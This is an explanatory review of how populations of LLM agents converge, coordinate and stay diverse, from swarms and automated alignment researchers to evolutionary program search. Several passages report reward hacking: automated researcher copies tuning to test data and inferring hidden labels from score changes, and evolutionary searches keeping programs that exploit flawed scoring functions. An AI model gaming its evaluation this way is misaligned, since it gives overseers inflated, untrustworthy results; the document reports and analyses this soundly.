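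Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, examined how population size affects the result. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations of thousands. In small populations, early chance events could lead to agreement on either word. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Size could also reverse a preference. A single copy of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay".

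In an earlier version of the paper, by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), the share of GPT-4o runs that ended on the favoured word rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% over four increasing population sizes. By the formula for isolated pairs, three groups that each choose the favoured word 62.6% of the time will include both words among their choices in 70% of cases. At 98.1%, they will do so in 6% of cases, and at 100%, never. At least for arbitrary choices like these, many small groups preserve more variety than a few large ones.

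### When agents see everyone's choice

In the naming game, each copy deals with one partner at a time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, instead showed each agent the choices of the whole group. They gave every agent one of two meaningless opinions, then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it a list of all the others' opinions and asked it to choose again. Let *m* be the majority's lead, meaning the difference in size between the two camps divided by the size of the group. For nearly all the models, an agent's chance of choosing the majority opinion was close to

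probability = ½ × (1 + tanh(*F* × *m*))

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. *F*, the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority and depends on the model and group size.

When 60% of the agents hold one opinion, *m* = 0.2. With *F* = 2, each agent chooses that opinion with a probability of 69%, so the majority tends to grow. With *F* = 0.5, the probability is only 55%, so the majority tends to shrink. A lasting majority can form once *F* exceeds 1. For everyone to agree within a reasonable time, *F* has to be above about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

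For most models, *F* fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that full agreement became impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

These limits seem to come from older models' trouble with long lists. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement with six models and found no limit for the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. GPT-4o followed narrow majorities less reliably as the list grew, but this decline disappeared when the prompt stated how many agents held each opinion. GPT-4o also had no such trouble when Itkin asked it which opinion was more common, so it may have been able to count but didn't do so unprompted. The exact limits are uncertain. Itkin puts GPT-4o's at about 900 agents, more than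 ten times the earlier estimate, partly because the two studies used different thresholds.

Following the majority helps agents agree on something arbitrary, such as a file format. It helps less in a search for better solutions, because the most common choice may not be the best. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up experiment in which models that made no mistakes comparing the lengths of lines on their own began to give wrong answers after reading that other participants had done so. De Marzo told Öz (2026), for *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the original results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

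### Redesigning a swarm

Developers can prevent many collisions by how they organise a swarm. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor began with agents of equal status that claimed tasks in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and 20 agents did about as much work as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. A version without locks ran more smoothly, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which split up the work, and workers, which carried it out. This solved most of the problems, and hundreds of agents went on to write a web browser with over a million lines of code, though it was far from polished.

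Later in 2026, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compared this older swarm with a redesigned one. Each had to write its own version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from the 835-page manual, without access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor gave both swarms the same models and amount of time, and graded the results with a test suite that the agents did not know about.

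| | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Test score at four hours, across four model combinations | 11% to 77% | 73% to 85% |
| Conflicting changes, with Grok 4.5 | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file, with Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages, with Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of code needed to pass every test, with Fable 5 as planner | 64,305 | 9,908 |

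All four new swarms eventually passed every test. In the old swarm, planners unaware of each other had duplicated components, and three of its 54 packages handled SQL, the database query language. In the new one, planners make the design decisions themselves and may not leave the same decision to two groups of workers. Agents record these decisions in shared documents that the code refers to. When two changes conflict, a neutral agent resolves them, and when a file grows too large, another agent splits it up. Cursor also varied what the reviewing agents could see and which models they ran on, so that they would miss different mistakes.

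Cursor made these changes together and wrote new version-control software at the same time, so the comparison can't show which change mattered most. It was also testing its own product on a single task. But the models were the same, and a drop from 70,000 conflicts to under 1,000 is too large to be chance. Anthropic's chief-executive prompt had made little difference in the game trial, perhaps because it changed only the agents' instructions. Cursor, by contrast, built several of its rules into the software that every change must pass through.

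Most of Cursor's changes reduce conflict and duplication but don't make agents try more varied solutions. Developers can also ask agents directly for varied solutions. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes doing this with several groups of agents, one with about 10,000 members.

### Training agents to coordinate

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will not keep writing such rules by hand. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Research, in which several copies investigate a question together. The prompt specified the copies' roles and how many to start for each kind of task. Epoch AI compares this with when users had to tell models to think step by step, which later training made unnecessary. Companies already have the computing power to train copies together by trial and error. A model that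 has seen the task should also be better at choosing the number of copies and dividing the work than someone writing a prompt in advance.

Epoch AI acknowledges that swarms are expensive. Claude Research used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, though it scored 90% higher on Anthropic's own test. The gains are large only for tasks that split into parts with little shared context. Epoch AI believes most economically important tasks split this way, but calls the true share an open question. It thought that within a year or two, major companies might well announce models trained to coordinate.

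By May 2026, there was at least one clear public case of a model trained to direct other agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviews published methods and identifies Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the clearest example. Moonshot trained it for this using reinforcement learning, and reports that K2.5 can direct up to 100 agents and K2.6 up to 300. OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed whether they trained their coding agents this way, so it isn't known whether such training explains Sonnet 5's better teamwork.

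None of the methods Zhang collected explicitly trained agents to decide when to stop. The rewards for coordination include those for finishing sooner through parallel work, dividing a task correctly and combining the results well. Such rewards could reduce the conflicts in Anthropic's game trials, but they give copies with the same weights no particular reason to try different approaches.

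## Giving copies different starting points, roles or base models

Developers can also build differences into a population of copies. The easiest way is to change what each copy reads at the start, for example by giving each its own research direction or role. Mixing different models is more work, but it varies the weights, which a prompt can't change.

### Nine automated researchers

Anthropic tried separate research directions on an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, a Qwen model with four billion parameters learned to judge which of two chat replies was better, using labels from a Qwen model with half a billion. Some of the labels were wrong, and the goal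 was to find a training method that made the stronger model as good as if they had all been right.

The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method that brings the student to 75% scores 0.75, because it closes 15 points of the 20-point gap.

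Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked in parallel, each in its own sandbox. They shared findings on a forum and code in a common store, and a server scored their predictions. Each copy received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or changing the weights of training examples. The copies chose their own ideas and experiments from there.

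The best method scored 0.97 after five days and 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The copies could use the researchers' code for those methods.

The 0.97 probably overstates how good the method is. The copies could submit as many predictions as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test data. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. The best method also worked on two kinds of task not used to develop it, scoring 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

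Wen and colleagues tested one of the copies' methods on the production model Claude Sonnet 4 and found a gain of only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this method the copies' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely. They also acknowledge that the copies' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

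### Whether the copies stayed apart

A second team of nine copies worked without separate directions. According to Anthropic, they all quickly settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, or just under 0.69. Most of the lead over the two researchers therefore did not depend on the directions, but the directed team closed nearly all of the remaining gap.

To measure how far the copies spread out, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, then calculated the entropy of the families in use at each moment. Nine copies in nine different families would have an entropy of 3.17 bits, and nine in the same family would have zero. The directed copies stayed spread out, while the undirected copies soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions.

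They also found several different methods that worked. One kept only the training examples whose labels fitted patterns in the student's internal representations and scored 0.75. Another started with the examples the teacher was most confident about and scored 0.68. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail, so a person choosing one direction for the whole team might well have excluded those.

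However, the comparison rests on one team of nine for each condition, and a later experiment with more teams found no such benefit. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes teams of five agents that tried to make a small model, Phi-4-mini, resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some teams received no human idea, some received one idea for all five agents, and some received a different idea for each agent. With seven teams of each type, neither kind of guidance helped. The teams given five ideas soon settled into one family of methods.

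The kind of guidance may explain the difference. The later teams received concrete ideas that people had proposed for this particular failure. An agent can test such an idea and drop it, whereas a broad direction can shape every idea that follows. During development, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Progress was much slower, partly because many of the ideas involved self-training and partly because ideas that sounded principled often failed in practice. But they did not test the pool at full scale, and the directed team's advantage could still be partly luck.

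An agent's own history can also keep it on one path. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes research agents that get stuck in "idea basins", where each new attempt is a variation on the last. Its method periodically splits the agent into several branches that keep its files but start with an empty conversation, then continues from the highest-scoring branch. On 13 long research and engineering tasks, this did better than one continuous run with the same computing budget. Removing the old conversation was enough to make the branches more useful, without anyone giving them a new direction.

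### Two diverse agents against sixteen identical ones

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared giving agents different roles with giving them different base models in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They tested three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. Teams of 2 to 16 agents either voted or debated for four rounds. The agents in a team were either identical or differed in role (such as "expert mathematician" or "careful logician"), base model, or both.

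| How agents differed | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones, voting | Agents needed, debating | Best accuracy at any team size, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 16 | 16 | 65.5% |
| Role | 8 | 12 | 66.0% |
| Base model | 4 | 4 | 71.5% |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 76.9% |

Yang and colleagues' explanation resembles the coverage formula. If each independent line of reasoning reveals any missing piece of evidence with probability α (not the α in Henrich's model), then after *K* lines, on average, a share of at most (1 − α)^*K* is still missing. Adding agents helps only if it raises *K*, and identical agents mostly repeat the same line.

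Since nobody can observe *K*, they estimate it from the similarity of the agents' answers. They embed each answer, put the similarities between all pairs in a matrix and divide the matrix by the number of answers. Its eigenvalues λ, which show how the answers are spread over different directions, then add up to 1. The estimate is

*K*\* = 2^*H*, where *H* = −Σ λ log₂ λ

For two answers with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. *K*\* is 1 when the answers are identical, 1.38 when their similarity is 0.8, and 2 when they are completely unrelated.

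This measure counts some variety that is of little use. On ARC, a test of school science questions, giving voting agents different roles raised *K*\* from 1.20 to 1.35 but accuracy by only 0.2 points. Mixing base models raised *K*\* less, to 1.25, but raised accuracy by 2.5 points. Different roles evidently changed the agents' writing more than their accuracy. *K*\* predicted accuracy much better when Yang and colleagues calculated it from correct answers alone, but this result is partly circular, because a team with more correct answers has more room for variety among them.

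The headline result that two diverse agents can beat sixteen identical ones also needs a different explanation when the agents vote. Two voters who disagree produce a tie. Unless the tie-break uses information about which answer is better, the pair's expected accuracy is a weighted average of the two agents' accuracies, however different their knowledge. The two diverse voters must therefore have been individually more accurate than the average identical agent. Better prompts may be one reason. In a separate test on formal logic, two GPT-5-mini agents scored 0% with the default prompt and 36% with roles. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the default prompt had probably caused some failure unrelated to reasoning, such as answers in the wrong format.

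The baseline also matters, because the figure for sixteen identical agents is an average over the three models, but a developer would normally use the best one. On the formal logic test, the mixed team can be compared with the best single model when both use roles. In debates, the mixed team trailed by one question with two agents but led by 14 points with eight. In votes, it ranged from 1.6 points behind to 4.0 points (five of the 126 questions) ahead. Mixing models therefore seems to help, but by less than the comparison of two agents with sixteen suggests. Yang and colleagues did not test large models or long tasks.

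### What a role can change

Giving a copy a role changes its context but not its weights, and this can be enough to vary the opinions copies express. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) asked seven models 100 questions on subjects such as religion and AI ethics, giving them anything from no role to a 150-word biography. A single sentence naming an occupation produced most of the gain in variety. It raised variety 2.5 times as much as the best of four other methods, which included a higher temperature and an instruction to consider diverse perspectives. Adding a name, age, race and place did not reliably increase variety, and it reduced variety on some models.

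But a teacher and a farmer who express different opinions may still make the same mistake in a proof. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) ran a simulated social network whose members each combined a persona taken from a real AI account with one of five base models. From an agent's writing style, they could identify its base model with 92% accuracy and its persona with 33%, which is 14 times chance, so personas also affected the style. With four models in the network, the base model explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments a post received, compared with 5.6% for the persona. Comment counts don't measure invention, but the result is consistent with the one from ARC, where changing the weights had more effect than changing the role.

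*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) also distinguishes the effect of personas from that of mixing models. Personas made creative work more varied in some forms of collaboration, and mixing five models increased the variety further.

### Errors that different companies' models share

Different weights don't guarantee independent errors, as the panel of nine judges from seven model families already showed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined this on a much larger scale, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer:

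| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed only 2 points more often on HELM and 7 points more often on Hugging Face than models from different companies, after accounting for accuracy and other features. Switching to another company's model therefore removes only a small part of the overlap. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

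Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

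Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Mistakes in the answer keys could contribute, because accurate models tend to agree when the key is wrong.

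Newer models from different companies also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between human forecasters.

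Mixing strong models with weak ones makes a group's errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

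### Diversity per unit of cost

The same trade-off appears when a model combines several answers into one. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared combining answers from six different models with combining six answers from the best of them. On a test of following instructions, the combined answer won 59.1% of comparisons when it drew on six models and 65.7% when it drew on only the best one. The loss in average quality from including weaker models outweighed the benefit of their variety. This matters less with a reliable checker, because bad answers waste tokens but do not affect the result.

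Giving copies different tools can add variety without adding weaker models. In *TUMIX*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 15 agents running the same Gemini model different ways to work. Some reasoned only in text, while others ran code, searched the web or did both. With nearly the same compute, the mixture beat repeated use of its best single agent, and its accuracy was up to 3.55% higher on average than that of the best competing method. Tools bring in information that is in neither the weights nor the other agents' contexts. Difficulty selecting the right answer still limited the gains. For at least 65% of the very hard questions in Humanity's Last Exam, at least one agent had the right answer, but the final answer was right for only about 34%. The share of questions that at least one agent got right also fell with each round in which the agents read one another's answers.

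The expected-best calculation can roughly estimate how much adding other base models helps a search with a good checker. Suppose results have a correlation of 0.8 between copies of one model and 0.5 between copies of different models, values in the range measured on short questions. The best result from a million copies of one model then lies 2.18 standard deviations above the average. Dividing the million equally among three equally good models raises this to 2.55. One model would need about 100 million copies to match that. But if the other two models were one standard deviation worse on average, the mixture would do no better than the first model alone.

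For the same number of calls, mixing models of similar ability probably helps most, and roles that change only an agent's persona help least. Broad research directions are harder to rank because the two experiments with automated researchers gave conflicting results. But giving a direction takes only one sentence per copy, so it is worth trying first if there is even a modest chance of a gain like the one from 0.69 to 0.97.

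## Evolutionary program search that keeps diverse solutions

A developer chooses differences in role, research direction and base model before the work starts, whereas evolutionary program search creates new differences as it runs. Software keeps an archive of programs written by copies of a model, shows a few of them to another copy and prompts it to write a better version. The archive keeps changing, so copies with identical weights seldom work from the same context. The choice of which programs to keep matters a lot, and researchers had studied it before language models could write programs.

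### Keeping solutions that are not the best

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to existing solutions, scores the results and builds mainly on those with the highest scores. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that on hard problems the score often leads the search into a dead end. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers apart. To get out, they first have to push their fingers together, which looks like a step in the wrong direction. A search that rewards only visible progress will discard such necessary steps.

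Lehman and Stanley's novelty search ignores the goal and rewards solutions for behaving differently from earlier ones. In a simulated maze with misleading paths, it took significantly fewer trials to produce robots that reached the goal than a search that rewarded progress. It also produced two-legged robots that walked further than those from the progress-based search. Lehman and Stanley don't consider it a cure-all, and it works poorly when solutions can behave in very many ways.

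MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced, rewards performance as well as novelty. It is a quality-diversity method, meaning that it keeps the best solution of each different kind and not only the best overall. The user chooses a score and a few features, and divides each feature into ranges. Together, the ranges form a grid. Suppose that the solutions are programs for planning delivery routes, with scores out of 100, and that the user sorts them by length and running time:

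| | Under 1 second | 1 to 10 seconds | Over 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 lines | 61 | 70 | empty |
| 50 lines or more | 58 | 83 | 90 |

A new program enters its cell if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the occupant, which it then replaces. Three new programs might fare as follows:

- A program with 40 lines takes 20 seconds and scores 64. Its cell is empty, so it stays.
- A program with 120 lines takes 5 seconds and scores 80. The occupant of its cell scores 83, so the new program is out, although it beats four of the six programs now in the grid.
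- A program with 30 lines takes half a second and scores 66. It replaces the one that scored 61.

A search that kept only the best program would have discarded all three. MAP-Elites picks the next parent at random from the occupied cells, so the program that scored 64 is as likely to have offspring as the one that scored 90. The offspring may also belong in a different cell from the parent. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all cells together gave better solutions in each cell than searching them separately. They attribute this to offspring landing in different cells from their parents.

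In partly connected human groups, limited contact keeps people from abandoning a less rewarding path too early. MAP-Elites has a rule that protects such paths, so they can survive even when every copy has access to every program.

### FunSearch and the value of its archive

Google DeepMind's FunSearch combined this kind of archive with a language model (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). The user writes a scoring function and a program skeleton with one function missing, and a model called Codey writes many versions of that function.

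FunSearch divides its archive into islands, which are subpopulations that evolve independently. For each prompt, the software picks an island and then two of its programs, favouring short ones with high scores. It lists the worse program first and asks the model for the next in the series. Periodically, it empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of one of the best programs from a surviving island.

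The best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, where no three points lie on a line. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, more than anyone had found before, though only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* tests which parts of FunSearch matter. The task was to find the largest possible admissible set, a structure mathematicians use to build large cap sets. Each version of the system ran five times.

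| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 2 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 |
| One island | 0 |
| No evolution, with the same initial prompt every time | 0 |
| No program skeleton | 0 |

These counts are too small to prove much. If one island worked as well as several, and two of the ten runs succeeded, both successes would still come from the complete system 22% of the time. The average size of the sets is more informative. Removing evolution was especially damaging, while the version with one island still found large sets. Building on earlier programs therefore mattered a great deal, and separate islands probably helped, but less. The single island also kept some variety, because FunSearch groups the programs within an island into clusters.

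Another test replaced the language model with random edits to the code. After more than 50 million programs, all the runs had levelled off at least 240 vectors short of the full 3,003. An archive alone was not enough to reach that size, and the model's knowledge of programming made its changes far more useful than random ones.

### AlphaEvolve step by step

FunSearch needed around a million programs for a result and changed only one short function. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can change hundreds of lines across a program and needs only thousands of samples from its models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with these steps:

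1. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version.
2. Software picks a parent from the archive, along with other programs to serve as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background that the user has provided. It can also vary the wording at random or add instructions that a model has written.
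4. A model proposes a change, usually as pieces of old code with their replacements. Gemini 2.0 Flash makes many quick proposals, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro makes occasional better ones.
5. Software applies the change and scores the new program. It can run easy tests first, so that poor programs drop out early.
6. The new program joins the archive with its scores and may become a parent itself.

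The archive combines ideas from MAP-Elites and island models, but Novikov and colleagues do not give the exact rule for choosing parents. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and code complexity as features the system uses to maintain variety. Users can also define several scores. This often improved results even when they cared about only one, perhaps because programs that do well on different measures give the model more varied examples.

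AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best comparable method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and it sped up a component of Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

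Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with a version that gave the model the same starting program every time. With the same computing budget, this version did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem, averaged over three runs. The comparison shows that building on earlier programs helps, but not whether keeping varied ones does, because no version built on earlier programs while storing only the best.

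### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made that missing comparison using coding agents that rewrite their own code. A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. It starts with one simple agent, made up of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions.

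In each of 80 rounds, software picks an agent from the archive. The agent examines its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The model's weights never change. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, whatever its score. An agent's chance of being picked rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, but never reaches zero.

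The best agent solved 50% of the software issues from SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. Zhang and colleagues compared several versions of the system on smaller sets of tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
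| The first agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the last version as lacking open-ended exploration. It is a weak competitor because one bad change handicaps every later agent. The version that always modifies the best agent better shows what weaker agents contribute, and it trailed the complete system by 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. The Polyglot gap is only four of 50 tasks, but three runs of the complete system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so variation between its runs is unlikely to explain the gap. There is no standard deviation for the other versions.

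Weaker agents seem to have helped produce the best SWE-bench agent. Twice in its line of descent, an agent scored lower than its parent, but later agents in that line beat all the others. A search that always built on the current best agent would have abandoned the line at those points.

### Successors from 2026

Newer systems mostly change how the search chooses what to build on. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. EvoX changes its own rule for selecting programs as it runs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a follow-up to the Darwin Gödel Machine, as able to edit its own self-improvement procedure. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its archive or its rule for choosing parents.

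*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system, which uses islands, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

It is hard to say which successor is strongest. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) ran three of these methods from up to 40 independent starting points and found that their ranking changed with the budget. On one task, the method that looked worst with one start was the best with 40. On another, the most efficient run length was well below the usual number of steps, and more starts would have helped more than longer runs.

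### Evolution against repeated sampling at equal cost

Studies usually compare evolution with plain sampling by having each write the same number of programs. But evolution's prompts contain earlier programs, so they are much longer than prompts that only describe the task. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that an evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent program used 4,000 to 6,000. With equal numbers of programs, evolution used almost six times as many tokens on average.

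They reanalysed 600 runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve on five tasks, all using GPT-5 mini, and compared each method with independent sampling on the same token budget. They also removed programs that exploited flaws in the scoring.

| Task | Evolution's best score compared with sampling's |
|---|---|
| Placing points so that the smallest triangle between them is as large as possible (the Heilbronn problem) | 23% to 28% better |
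| Planning data transfers between cloud regions | 1% worse to 5% better |
| Packing circles into a square | 1% to 4% better |
| Scheduling database transactions | 2% to 4% better |
| Scheduling work for language models | within 1% |

These margins are lower bounds, because sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks by the end of the comparison, while evolution was still improving. The budget also covered only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs, because Oved and colleagues had no more independent programs to compare.

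In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested several methods, each with a $20 budget, on packing 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. Independent sampling reached 2.632, and ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system, reached 2.636. The 0.15% difference matters because only ShinkaEvolve's result would have beaten the record before AlphaEvolve, which was 2.634.

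Independent sampling, though, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems. Gideoni and colleagues also tested a simple sequential method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine. Each ShinkaEvolve result comes from a single run, so these counts could easily shift by one or two. Still, showing the model a changing set of earlier programs seems to provide much of the benefit of evolution, even when the programs are chosen at random.

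Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems, with 50 programs per problem. One possible reason is that ShinkaEvolve builds each step on earlier ones and can keep developing a poor approach for too long.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a result more favourable to evolution, for programs that divide capacity in mobile networks. With 64 proposals for each method, evolution kept improving, while plain prompting gained little after its first few attempts. But the comparison equalised proposals rather than tokens, so evolution probably had the larger token budget.

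### What a changing archive adds

When copies make repeated attempts at one prompt, the distribution of answers to that prompt limits how fast coverage rises. Putting a different parent program in the prompt changes that distribution. If one copy sees a method that adds random noise and another sees a method that proceeds in fixed steps, the most likely improvement will be different for each. The same weights can then produce more varied trials than they would from a fixed prompt, much as copies gave more independent estimates when each read a different memo.

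An archive also makes long sequences of improvements possible. One of AlphaEvolve's programs for finding matrix methods took 15 successive changes. Suppose a copy has a one-in-ten chance of making each change once the earlier ones are in place. A copy that had to make all 15 at once would succeed once in 10^15 attempts. If the archive saves every improvement, the sequence takes about 150 proposals on average. At the average cost that Oved and colleagues measured, those proposals cost as much as about 850 independent attempts.

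The example assumes that every change raises the score. If some changes lower it at first, a search that keeps only the best program will discard them, while a varied archive may keep them long enough for the next change to raise the score. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best line of descent followed this pattern.

It also explains why the benefit varies so much between tasks. If a copy has a fair chance of writing a good solution in one attempt, an archive has little to accumulate. Oved and colleagues think that evolution helps on the Heilbronn problem because a good solution can keep improving through many small edits, and that on the other four tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good.

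### What the archive depends on

An archive needs a scoring function, and it can amplify that function's mistakes. In Oved and colleagues' data, AdaEvolve seemed to do five times better than sampling on transaction scheduling, but the scoring function had accepted a best program that scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. Once they required programs to schedule every transaction, the advantage shrank to 2%. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit. Sampling might find such a flaw once, but an evolutionary search keeps the program that exploits it as an improvement and generates new programs from it.

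People also decide what counts as different. In the delivery example, the grid sorts programs by length and speed, so it may keep both a long and a short program that use the same idea. It may also discard a program that uses quite a different idea from another of the same length and speed. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids such categories by favouring agents with few offspring, but people chose that rule too.

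Choosing the right formulation of the problem can matter more than either rule. On one inequality from Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve and all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested improved the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions, both simple methods and ShinkaEvolve reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The human change improved the bound almost 20 times as much as the search had. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) similarly describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

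Finally, the model has to be able to propose the next step. On the problem of fitting as many spheres as possible around a central sphere of the same size, so that all of them touch it, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 in 11 dimensions. None of the methods Gideoni and colleagues tested got beyond 438. They note that models often try to construct an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the gap doesn't show a fixed limit. But an archive contains only what models have written and what people have added, so if no copy proposes a useful change, the archive has no improvement to preserve.

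### Whether any of these systems is open-ended

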